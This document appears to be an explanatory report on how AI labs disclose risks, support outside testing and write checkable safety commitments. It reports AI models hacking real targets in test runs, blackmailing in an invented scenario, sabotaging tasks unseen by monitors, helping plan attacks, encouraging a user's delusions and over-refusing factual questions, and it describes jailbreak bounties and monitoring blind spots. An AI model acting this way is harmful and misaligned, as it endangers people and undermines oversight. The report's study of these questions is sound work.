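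Anthropic later had another of its models search the stored conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and most of the others came from people it had asked to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 of the attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

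This account is detailed enough for a reader to see its weak point, which is that the reassurance depends on how well the model searched. Staff read only a small part of what the model flagged and, as far as the account shows, none of what it didn't flag. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take long, repeated conversations, and that most of the conversations here were short. It still concluded that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

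The discovery also undermined the February report. Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low", although it published "very low" at the time. The report had not considered the contractor platforms, so nobody could have found the error by reading it.

### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic removed some text from the public version of the August report, including descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring that it wanted to keep out of search engines and the training data of future models. The report lists ten measures that protect the model weights but, according to the security blog post, withholds caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't rely fully on any of the ten.

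Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the draft misalignment chapter and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the chapter as candid overall but more reassuring in one part than the full record supported. It also criticised Anthropic for entirely removing one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have included a less specific account. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

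A model reviewing its own maker's assessment of it is not independent, as the review stated, but the review did reveal that something important was missing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so by the time it was published. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

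The report includes only some of Anthropic's process failures, which the company calls a "representative sample". Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved modestly, on the assumption that the undisclosed failures are no worse. That is a reasonable response to a voluntary disclosure, but the assumption is a large one. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would unfairly place Anthropic below those that had admitted none.

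### Incident reports

With incident reports, unlike the other documents, someone outside the lab often has evidence too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic mentioned the test in its August report but had not yet seen the transcripts. It could not have kept the event quiet, because AISI held the evidence.

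An incident that the lab finds itself is harder to check. After learning of OpenAI's troubles, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked real organisations. Members of the US Congress wrote to the company on 10 August, complaining that it had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from the same office listed what was still unclear, including which period and models the review covered, what instructions the models had received, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other cases. Without those answers, nobody can apply the rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs to other models or tests.

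Labs also publish reports about misuse by customers. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they can't show how common it is, because they contain only cases the company detected and chose to publish.

### Reasons for withholding, and the cost

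Anthropic's general reasons for redacting its risk reports are to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, much like those in the Seoul commitments. According to its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the full text to technical employees and an internal team that tests the company's arguments, and plans to give it to some outside reviewers. It asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

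Security is a strong reason to withhold details about monitoring, since a published list of blind spots would help both a thief and a misaligned model. Legal exposure may be another. The congressional letter of 10 August asked about potential negligence, and a company that expects such questions has an incentive to describe its mistakes in general terms.

Commercial secrecy causes the most trouble for readers because the information withheld may be the evidence itself. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's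 work harder to check. He argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

His argument has some force. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that readers can only decide whether to trust METR's judgement, because they can't weigh its conclusion for themselves. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, and the public report omits most of the reasoning behind that figure.

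METR reduced the damage from withheld evidence by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table takes a lab very little effort, and it at least lets readers be more cautious about conclusions that depend on withheld evidence.

### Proposals for a minimum

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological tests. To meet it, a lab should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, and how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability. The lab should also report the model's results beside a baseline, such as the scores of human experts, and explain how the results affected its conclusion about risk. The standard comes with a three-page template, so following it need not take much work.

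With this information, a reader could tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one. If a model scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the reader needs to know whether experts score 30% or 90% to interpret the result. STREAM can't show that the lab reported the results honestly, and it doesn't cover evidence from internal monitoring or incidents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including their data, computing power, models, and how people use them. One indicator covers how a company obtained its training data. For this, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists crawling the public web, licensing data from other parties, and generating data with models. The answer gives only these categories, so readers can't use it to inspect the data.

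The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may come from changes in the method, since that edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers still concluded that transparency had declined. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

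IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM was among the companies that METR did not credit with a safety framework in the same month. The index measures how open companies are about their models in general, so a high score does not show that a company has published a good account of severe risks.

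## How do labs support published research and outside participation?

System cards and risk reports describe a lab's own models. Labs also publish research that others can build on, such as methods of testing models and studies of how AI affects jobs. Some outsiders do their own research with a lab's money or on its systems. Much of this is voluntary, and the lab usually decides which papers to publish and whom to let in.

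### What a lab chooses to publish

Researchers at a lab generally need the company's permission to publish a paper. The company may withhold a paper for security or competitive reasons, or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which, as with the gaps in a risk report.

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early case of a lab withholding a language model for fear of misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a small version, worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

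Four years later, OpenAI openly cited competition as well as safety as a reason for withholding details about a model. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 listed the model's exam results but left out its size, design, training data and the computing power used to train it.

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing. Sifted reports that it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to the search company Zeta Alpha. That count covers influential AI papers of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much safety research DeepMind published. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI that it considered strategically sensitive. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting.

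Former staff also described decisions that the embargo doesn't explain. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing a rival's flaws seems unlikely to reduce Google's technical lead, so if the accounts are right, reputation and relations between companies probably mattered as well.

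DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. Teams working on commercial products now get more resources than those doing research.

A six-month delay does little harm if the paper describes a general method, but if it describes a fault in a current model, the company may have replaced the model before anyone outside can check the finding.

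The stricter rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work, told Fortune that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The evidence for a link is mostly timing. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, which doesn't publish everything either. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies like Anthropic do much of their alignment testing internally and publish it late or not at all.

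### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Unfavourable findings by OpenAI's economic researchers could directly hurt the company. One of the researchers, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and now works at METR. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED, which broke the story, had four sources and reported that at least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI had become more guarded about material such as data on the jobs that AI might replace.

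According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Futurism's *Closed Book* describes a memo that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, sent to staff soon after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. This is a reasonable ambition, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can build solutions and still publish the figures that show why people need them.

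OpenAI continues to publish about AI and work. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, from spring 2026, it warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact" and promises to release more data. But nobody can tell from its published studies whether it shelved others with less welcome results. Medicine partly addresses this problem by having drug companies register many of their trials before the results are known. AI labs could do the same for their economic studies, which would let readers see which ones were never published.

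Labs publish research on their models through several regular outlets. Anthropic runs one website for alignment research and another for its red team, and OpenAI posts standard safety results on its safety evaluations hub. Some of the most useful releases are the tests themselves, because outsiders can run them on a new model instead of waiting for a company to publish another paper. By August 2025, Anthropic had been working to release several of its own tests, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

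### Schemes for outsiders

An outside researcher's independence depends largely on who sets the terms. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) separates testing by a lab's own staff, testing under contract to the lab, and testing by people who have no contract with it. The schemes in the table mostly put outsiders under the lab's terms. Specialist organisations also test some models for labs before release.

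| Scheme and date | Who can take part | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange, November 2026 | Researchers whom OpenAI selects | Support from OpenAI's economists | Original projects that protect privacy |
| OpenAI economists in residence and visiting researchers, November 2026 | Professors, part-time; graduate students | A place with OpenAI's economics team | Professors lead their own work but also contribute to OpenAI's |
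| OpenAI red-teaming network, early 2026 | Specialists who apply and pass vetting | Commissioned testing, for some only 5 to 10 hours a year | OpenAI chooses the tester for each task |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, March 2026 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak; free access to a model for testing | A non-disclosure agreement; consent needed to publish a jailbreak |
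| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Security researchers, except those under US sanctions or living in sanctioned countries | Payment for flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks excluded; written confirmation needed before disclosure |

The Economic Research Exchange is the newest of these. On the programme's page, OpenAI lists fourteen individuals or teams in the first cohort, nineteen people in all, from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley. It describes their work as "bold, independent inquiry". OpenAI gives no sums of money there and doesn't say whether it can ask for changes before a paper comes out. After the dispute with Cunningham, applicants have reason to settle the question of changes first.

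The red-teaming network gives OpenAI more control. OpenAI commissions each piece of work and can choose which members do it, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains. This makes sense when OpenAI needs an expert in, say, chemical weapons. It is less useful to a member who has noticed a problem OpenAI didn't ask about, although researchers in safety and misuse can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme.

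In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic (2026) offers a bounty specifically for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning techniques that reliably get forbidden answers to a wide range of questions. It gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and pays according to how accurate and detailed the resulting answers are. The company has changed the scheme several times. One version gave participants access to a safeguard before its release. Another ended in May 2025, when Anthropic moved its participants to an invite-only programme for testing the filters on Claude Opus 4.

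Participants in the current scheme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but little else. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, while Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but less so afterwards. The rule also means that outsiders depend on Anthropic to learn how many people have beaten its filters.

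Other schemes offer credits, salaries or grants. Anthropic's help centre lists an External Researcher Access Program, which provides free use of its models for safety research. In December 2024, the company announced a fellowship that paid outsiders to do safety research with its staff as mentors. The Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for independent research. Researchers paid from such a fund have less reason to please any one company, though the companies still share an interest in the industry's reputation.

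Labs have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans help write a set of principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how models should behave. Neither project gave participants any power over the rules for the companies' commercial models.

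### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first major one of its kind between labs. Both companies had the staff and tools to find faults that most outsiders would miss, and a commercial reason to look for them.

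Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both used the public developer API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run. The results therefore concern the models themselves more than products such as ChatGPT, which have extra instructions and protections.

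For its largest test, Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated investigator. The investigator started from 250 scenario instructions and played a user or a company in each, often over dozens of messages. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested, and staff also read some of them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

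OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. In some, it hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to make the model reveal it. In others, it asked the model for facts about real people with web search turned off. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on 13 scenarios in which a model could gain something by breaking a promise or lying about its work.

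| Test | Main finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse (Anthropic) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than either Claude model | The scenarios included instructions that encouraged cooperation |
| Blackmail in an invented company (Anthropic) | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models |
| Hidden sabotage (Anthropic) | The Claude models succeeded more often | Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage |
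| Conflicting instructions (OpenAI) | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 | OpenAI's testers had found the attacks by trying them on its own models |
| Jailbreaks (OpenAI) | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini | In one scenario, errors by the automated grader accounted for the gap with o3 |
| Factual questions (OpenAI) | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | The models couldn't search the web |
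| Scheming (OpenAI) | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least | OpenAI had designed most of the scenarios to catch its own smaller models |

The findings on misuse were the most worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks or make bombs and drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 also helped with some of these requests but tended to need a more elaborate excuse. Nearly all the models were also sycophantic to some degree. In some long conversations, a model first advised a user with delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions when the user ignored the advice.

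Neither company thought the results were good enough for an exact ranking, and they were right. A team that develops attacks on its own model learns that model's weaknesses, and the same attacks may miss different weaknesses in a rival's model. Claude's high score on conflicting instructions is therefore less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios may likewise miss weaknesses in the other company's models, because Anthropic built them around Claude's known faults.

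Anthropic gave OpenAI's models their tools in a plain-text format it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Bowman and colleagues think this explains most of the difference in the sabotage test.

Their summary is also more favourable to o4-mini than their detailed results are. It describes both o3 and o4-mini as aligned at least as well as Claude overall, but in the main behavioural test o4-mini did worse than Claude on many measures, including cooperation with misuse.

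OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement, mostly in areas OpenAI was already working on. Each company reported, based on its own evidence, that its next model had improved. All the models in the exercise were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results were published.

The companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. Anthropic expected such work to remain a small part of its testing because it takes so much organising, and thought releasing test materials openly would reach more people. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. It wanted more standard software for them, and thought government institutes such as the UK's AISI could help provide it.

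### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can look for faults in a released model, but doing so may break the lab's rules. Usage policies typically forbid people to seek harmful answers, which researchers have to do to test whether a model gives them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies and found that the terms generally let a company close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even sue the researcher.

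Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work, and such suspensions could cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but a researcher who needs the same account for all their other work may still not want to risk losing it.

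Several labs promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. These promises covered flaws such as those that let someone break into another person's account, but usually left out jailbreaks, hate speech and other faults in what a model says. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. To make this workable, the company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or give people a proper appeal after a suspension.

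Criminals could pretend to be researchers. The proposal addresses this risk well for lawsuits, because protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model to plan an attack would get no protection by calling it research. Abuse is harder to prevent with accounts, since a person with an unrestricted account could do damage before anyone reviewed the case. Longpre and colleagues accept that labs may need to check some researchers in advance.

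A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty schemes, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect such work by law.

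### Who has adopted a safe harbour?

OpenAI acted first, extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Other companies made slow progress. In February 2025, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, was still complaining that few companies supported outside testers and that some suspended people who reported flaws. Two months later, in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre wrote that Google alone had paid $12 million in a year to people who found security flaws in its software, while people who found other faults in AI had no legal protection and little prospect of payment.

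In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made framework for companies (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise not to take legal action over it. They also agree to support researchers if a third party sues over authorised work. Companies can advertise their participation with a banner on their HackerOne profile, so adoption should be easy to check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when CyberScoop asked for comment.

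Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 keeps both of the restrictions that Longpre and colleagues criticised. Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It excludes jailbreaks from the scheme but invites people to report them by email. The entry for the new AI safe harbour in HackerOne's record of the policy was blank that month, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic had refused to adopt it. An older Anthropic programme, now closed to new reports, carried HackerOne's standard protection for ordinary security research.

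In the same policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until Anthropic gives written confirmation, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so.

Such delays can affect other companies, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. *Position* (Longpre, 2025) therefore called for a shared system that would pass reports to every affected developer. Anthropic's security policy lets researchers warn other organisations about similar flaws in their services. The rules of its jailbreak bounty do not include this permission, and as written they would require a participant to get Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI.

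### Do labs shape what outsiders study?

A lab that chooses its researchers can influence what they study without editing their papers. In some schemes this is deliberate. To receive Anthropic's $35,000, a researcher must work on biological questions, even if they have better ideas about manipulation. This misleads nobody, but it draws skilled people towards the dangers the lab has already chosen to focus on.

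The less visible effects are harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder subjects for fear of repercussions, for example by testing text rather than images, which might have produced more shocking results. They also had a strong impression that people who knew OpenAI staff got into its access programmes more easily. Applicants without connections sometimes received no reply.

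This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues in early 2024. The paper acknowledges that the sample is skewed, since it leaves out anyone whom the rules had discouraged from doing the research at all. Some of what the authors saw may also have an innocent explanation. Most outside testing at the time focused on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's models. Llama was popular because researchers could download it and test it without risking the loss of an account, and OpenAI's models were popular partly because so many people used them. Ease of access clearly influenced what researchers studied, but that doesn't mean any lab was steering them away from bad news.

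The reports about DeepMind and OpenAI are more direct evidence of interference with findings, but they concern employees, whose work a company controls far more closely than a grant-holder's. Finding out whether the same thing happens to outsiders would require comparing the applications that labs accept with those they reject. Longpre and colleagues found that access programmes often don't tell applicants they have been rejected. Labs could publish the subjects of rejected applications without naming the applicants, so that others could check whether applications on awkward subjects are rejected more often.

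## What makes a commitment checkable?

Nobody can check a promise without knowing what would count as breaking it. Many of the promises in safety frameworks leave this open, sometimes because of a single word. Seven questions help a reader find the gap:

1. Who must act?
2. What event triggers the duty?
3. What exactly must they do?
4. By when?
5. What record would show that they did it?
6. Who may see that record?
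7. What happens if they fail?

One promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does well on most of these questions. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must describe the company's position on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report serves as the record, and anyone can read it. The duty to publish began on 24 February 2026. The next report came out on 14 August, within six months, and covered events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. Readers can therefore confirm from these dates that Anthropic met both time limits. Only the seventh question has no clear answer, since the policy names no penalty for a late report.

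Another duty in the same policy is harder to check than it looks. If Anthropic is using a model internally that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses such risks. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic makes that determination, and a company can delay the deadline by putting off the decision. Critics have already disputed how Anthropic applied an earlier version of this rule to its Mythos model.

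### Where the evidence is

Even a precise promise may depend on evidence that outsiders can't get. The examples below all come from Anthropic's current policy.

| Evidence needed | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes | Anyone |
| Use of the released model | Keep filters against dangerous biological requests at least as robust as the first ones | Anyone with an account, though the tests may break the usage rules and need a baseline from the old filters |
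| Internal records | Share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees; update the board every quarter on reports of non-compliance | Staff, or an outsider who can see the records |
| Judgement that no record settles | "Strongly consider" pausing to make models safer | Nobody can settle it |

Readers can easily misjudge how a commitment can be checked, as Anthropic's filters show. Anyone can send a dangerous question to the public product and see whether it refuses. But that test would have missed the eleven months in which the filters were off on its contractors' platforms, because the evidence was in the company's own systems.

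Some commitments that depend on judgement also include a step that can be checked against records. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a risky model by arguing that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. An auditor could use the minutes to check that both approved it, but not whether they were right to.

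### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A number can make a promise look more checkable than it is. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the computing power a lab uses to train and run its models.

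OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, or whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not yet received. The pledge also applied to a fixed amount, while the company's total was likely to grow. In an invented example, OpenAI has secured 100 units by July 2023, uses 100 units in the following year, and then doubles its use every year. The pledge would total 20 units. The table shows two ways of allocating them.

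| Year (invented figures) | Total compute used | Equal instalments | Share of that year's total | Most paid at the end | Share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 17 | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 20 | 1.3% |

In this example, OpenAI could keep its pledge while using just over 1% of its compute on the problem. Someone who took the pledge to mean 20% of all the compute the company used would expect 300 units, fifteen times as much.

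According to one source quoted in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after Sutskever and other directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive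 in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to provide the 20% it had pledged or, failing that, what percentage it was actually spending on safety research (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* quotes.

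The 2023 announcement partly supports this reading. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described as separate from its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to keep.

A later figure doesn't settle whether the pledge was kept either. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. The figure is second-hand, and the summary doesn't give the total used to calculate it. In the invented example, a company keeping the pledge could report a similar share.

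Kahn's sources are good evidence that OpenAI denied the team resources it had reason to expect. They can't show that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and other teams' work might count. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for alignment, and which projects it counts.

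### Discretion and amendment

Many commitments are hard to check because they contain no numbers. A lab that promises "adequate" safeguards, or no "meaningful" increase in risk, usually decides for itself what those words require. An outsider can criticise that decision but will struggle to show that the lab broke its commitment. Commitments with exceptions for what rivals do are also hard to check, because an outsider needs evidence about several companies to learn whether one of them had a duty at all.

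A lab can also change a promise shortly before it has to keep it. In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. Earlier that month, it had amended the standard's security requirements to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who steal a model. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and logged it publicly. Anyone who later checked the company against its policy would have used the narrower standard.

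Anthropic's old policy also set a threshold for automated research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, two weeks after acknowledging that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the new version had a single, higher threshold and no longer committed Anthropic to producing that explanation. Anthropic had done some of this work voluntarily by publishing a report on the sabotage risk from its latest model.

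### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

The same rewrite removed the 2023 pledge to pause, the best-known promise in the field. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that Anthropic's safety levels "implicitly" required a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

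Anthropic's commitment to the restrictions in its Responsible Scaling Policy was always weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

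Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general pledge with promises for particular situations. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
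| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

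The last row does not appear in the policy but follows from the other three. It is also the situation that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell either. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. That threshold now defines a highly capable model, but a duty to delay would still depend on what the company believed about its rivals. In other circumstances, it may still pause but has no duty to.

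Apart from competition, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged in a report that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

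Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's arguments, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. This is a real problem, but it arises because the company itself decides whether its model has reached the threshold. Anthropic could also have reduced the problem by keeping the pause and letting an outsider make that decision.

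Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, worrying that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They became more favourable partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and partly because the new Risk Reports disclose more. They think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it won't follow.

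That is right as far as honesty goes, but the old pledge was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. If Anthropic had found the risk unacceptable and carried on, it would have had to explain publicly why it had not paused as promised. It could have preserved some of this pressure by promising several months' notice before weakening any commitment. Its current policy lets it publish changes as late as the day they take effect.

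### Should evidence come before verification?

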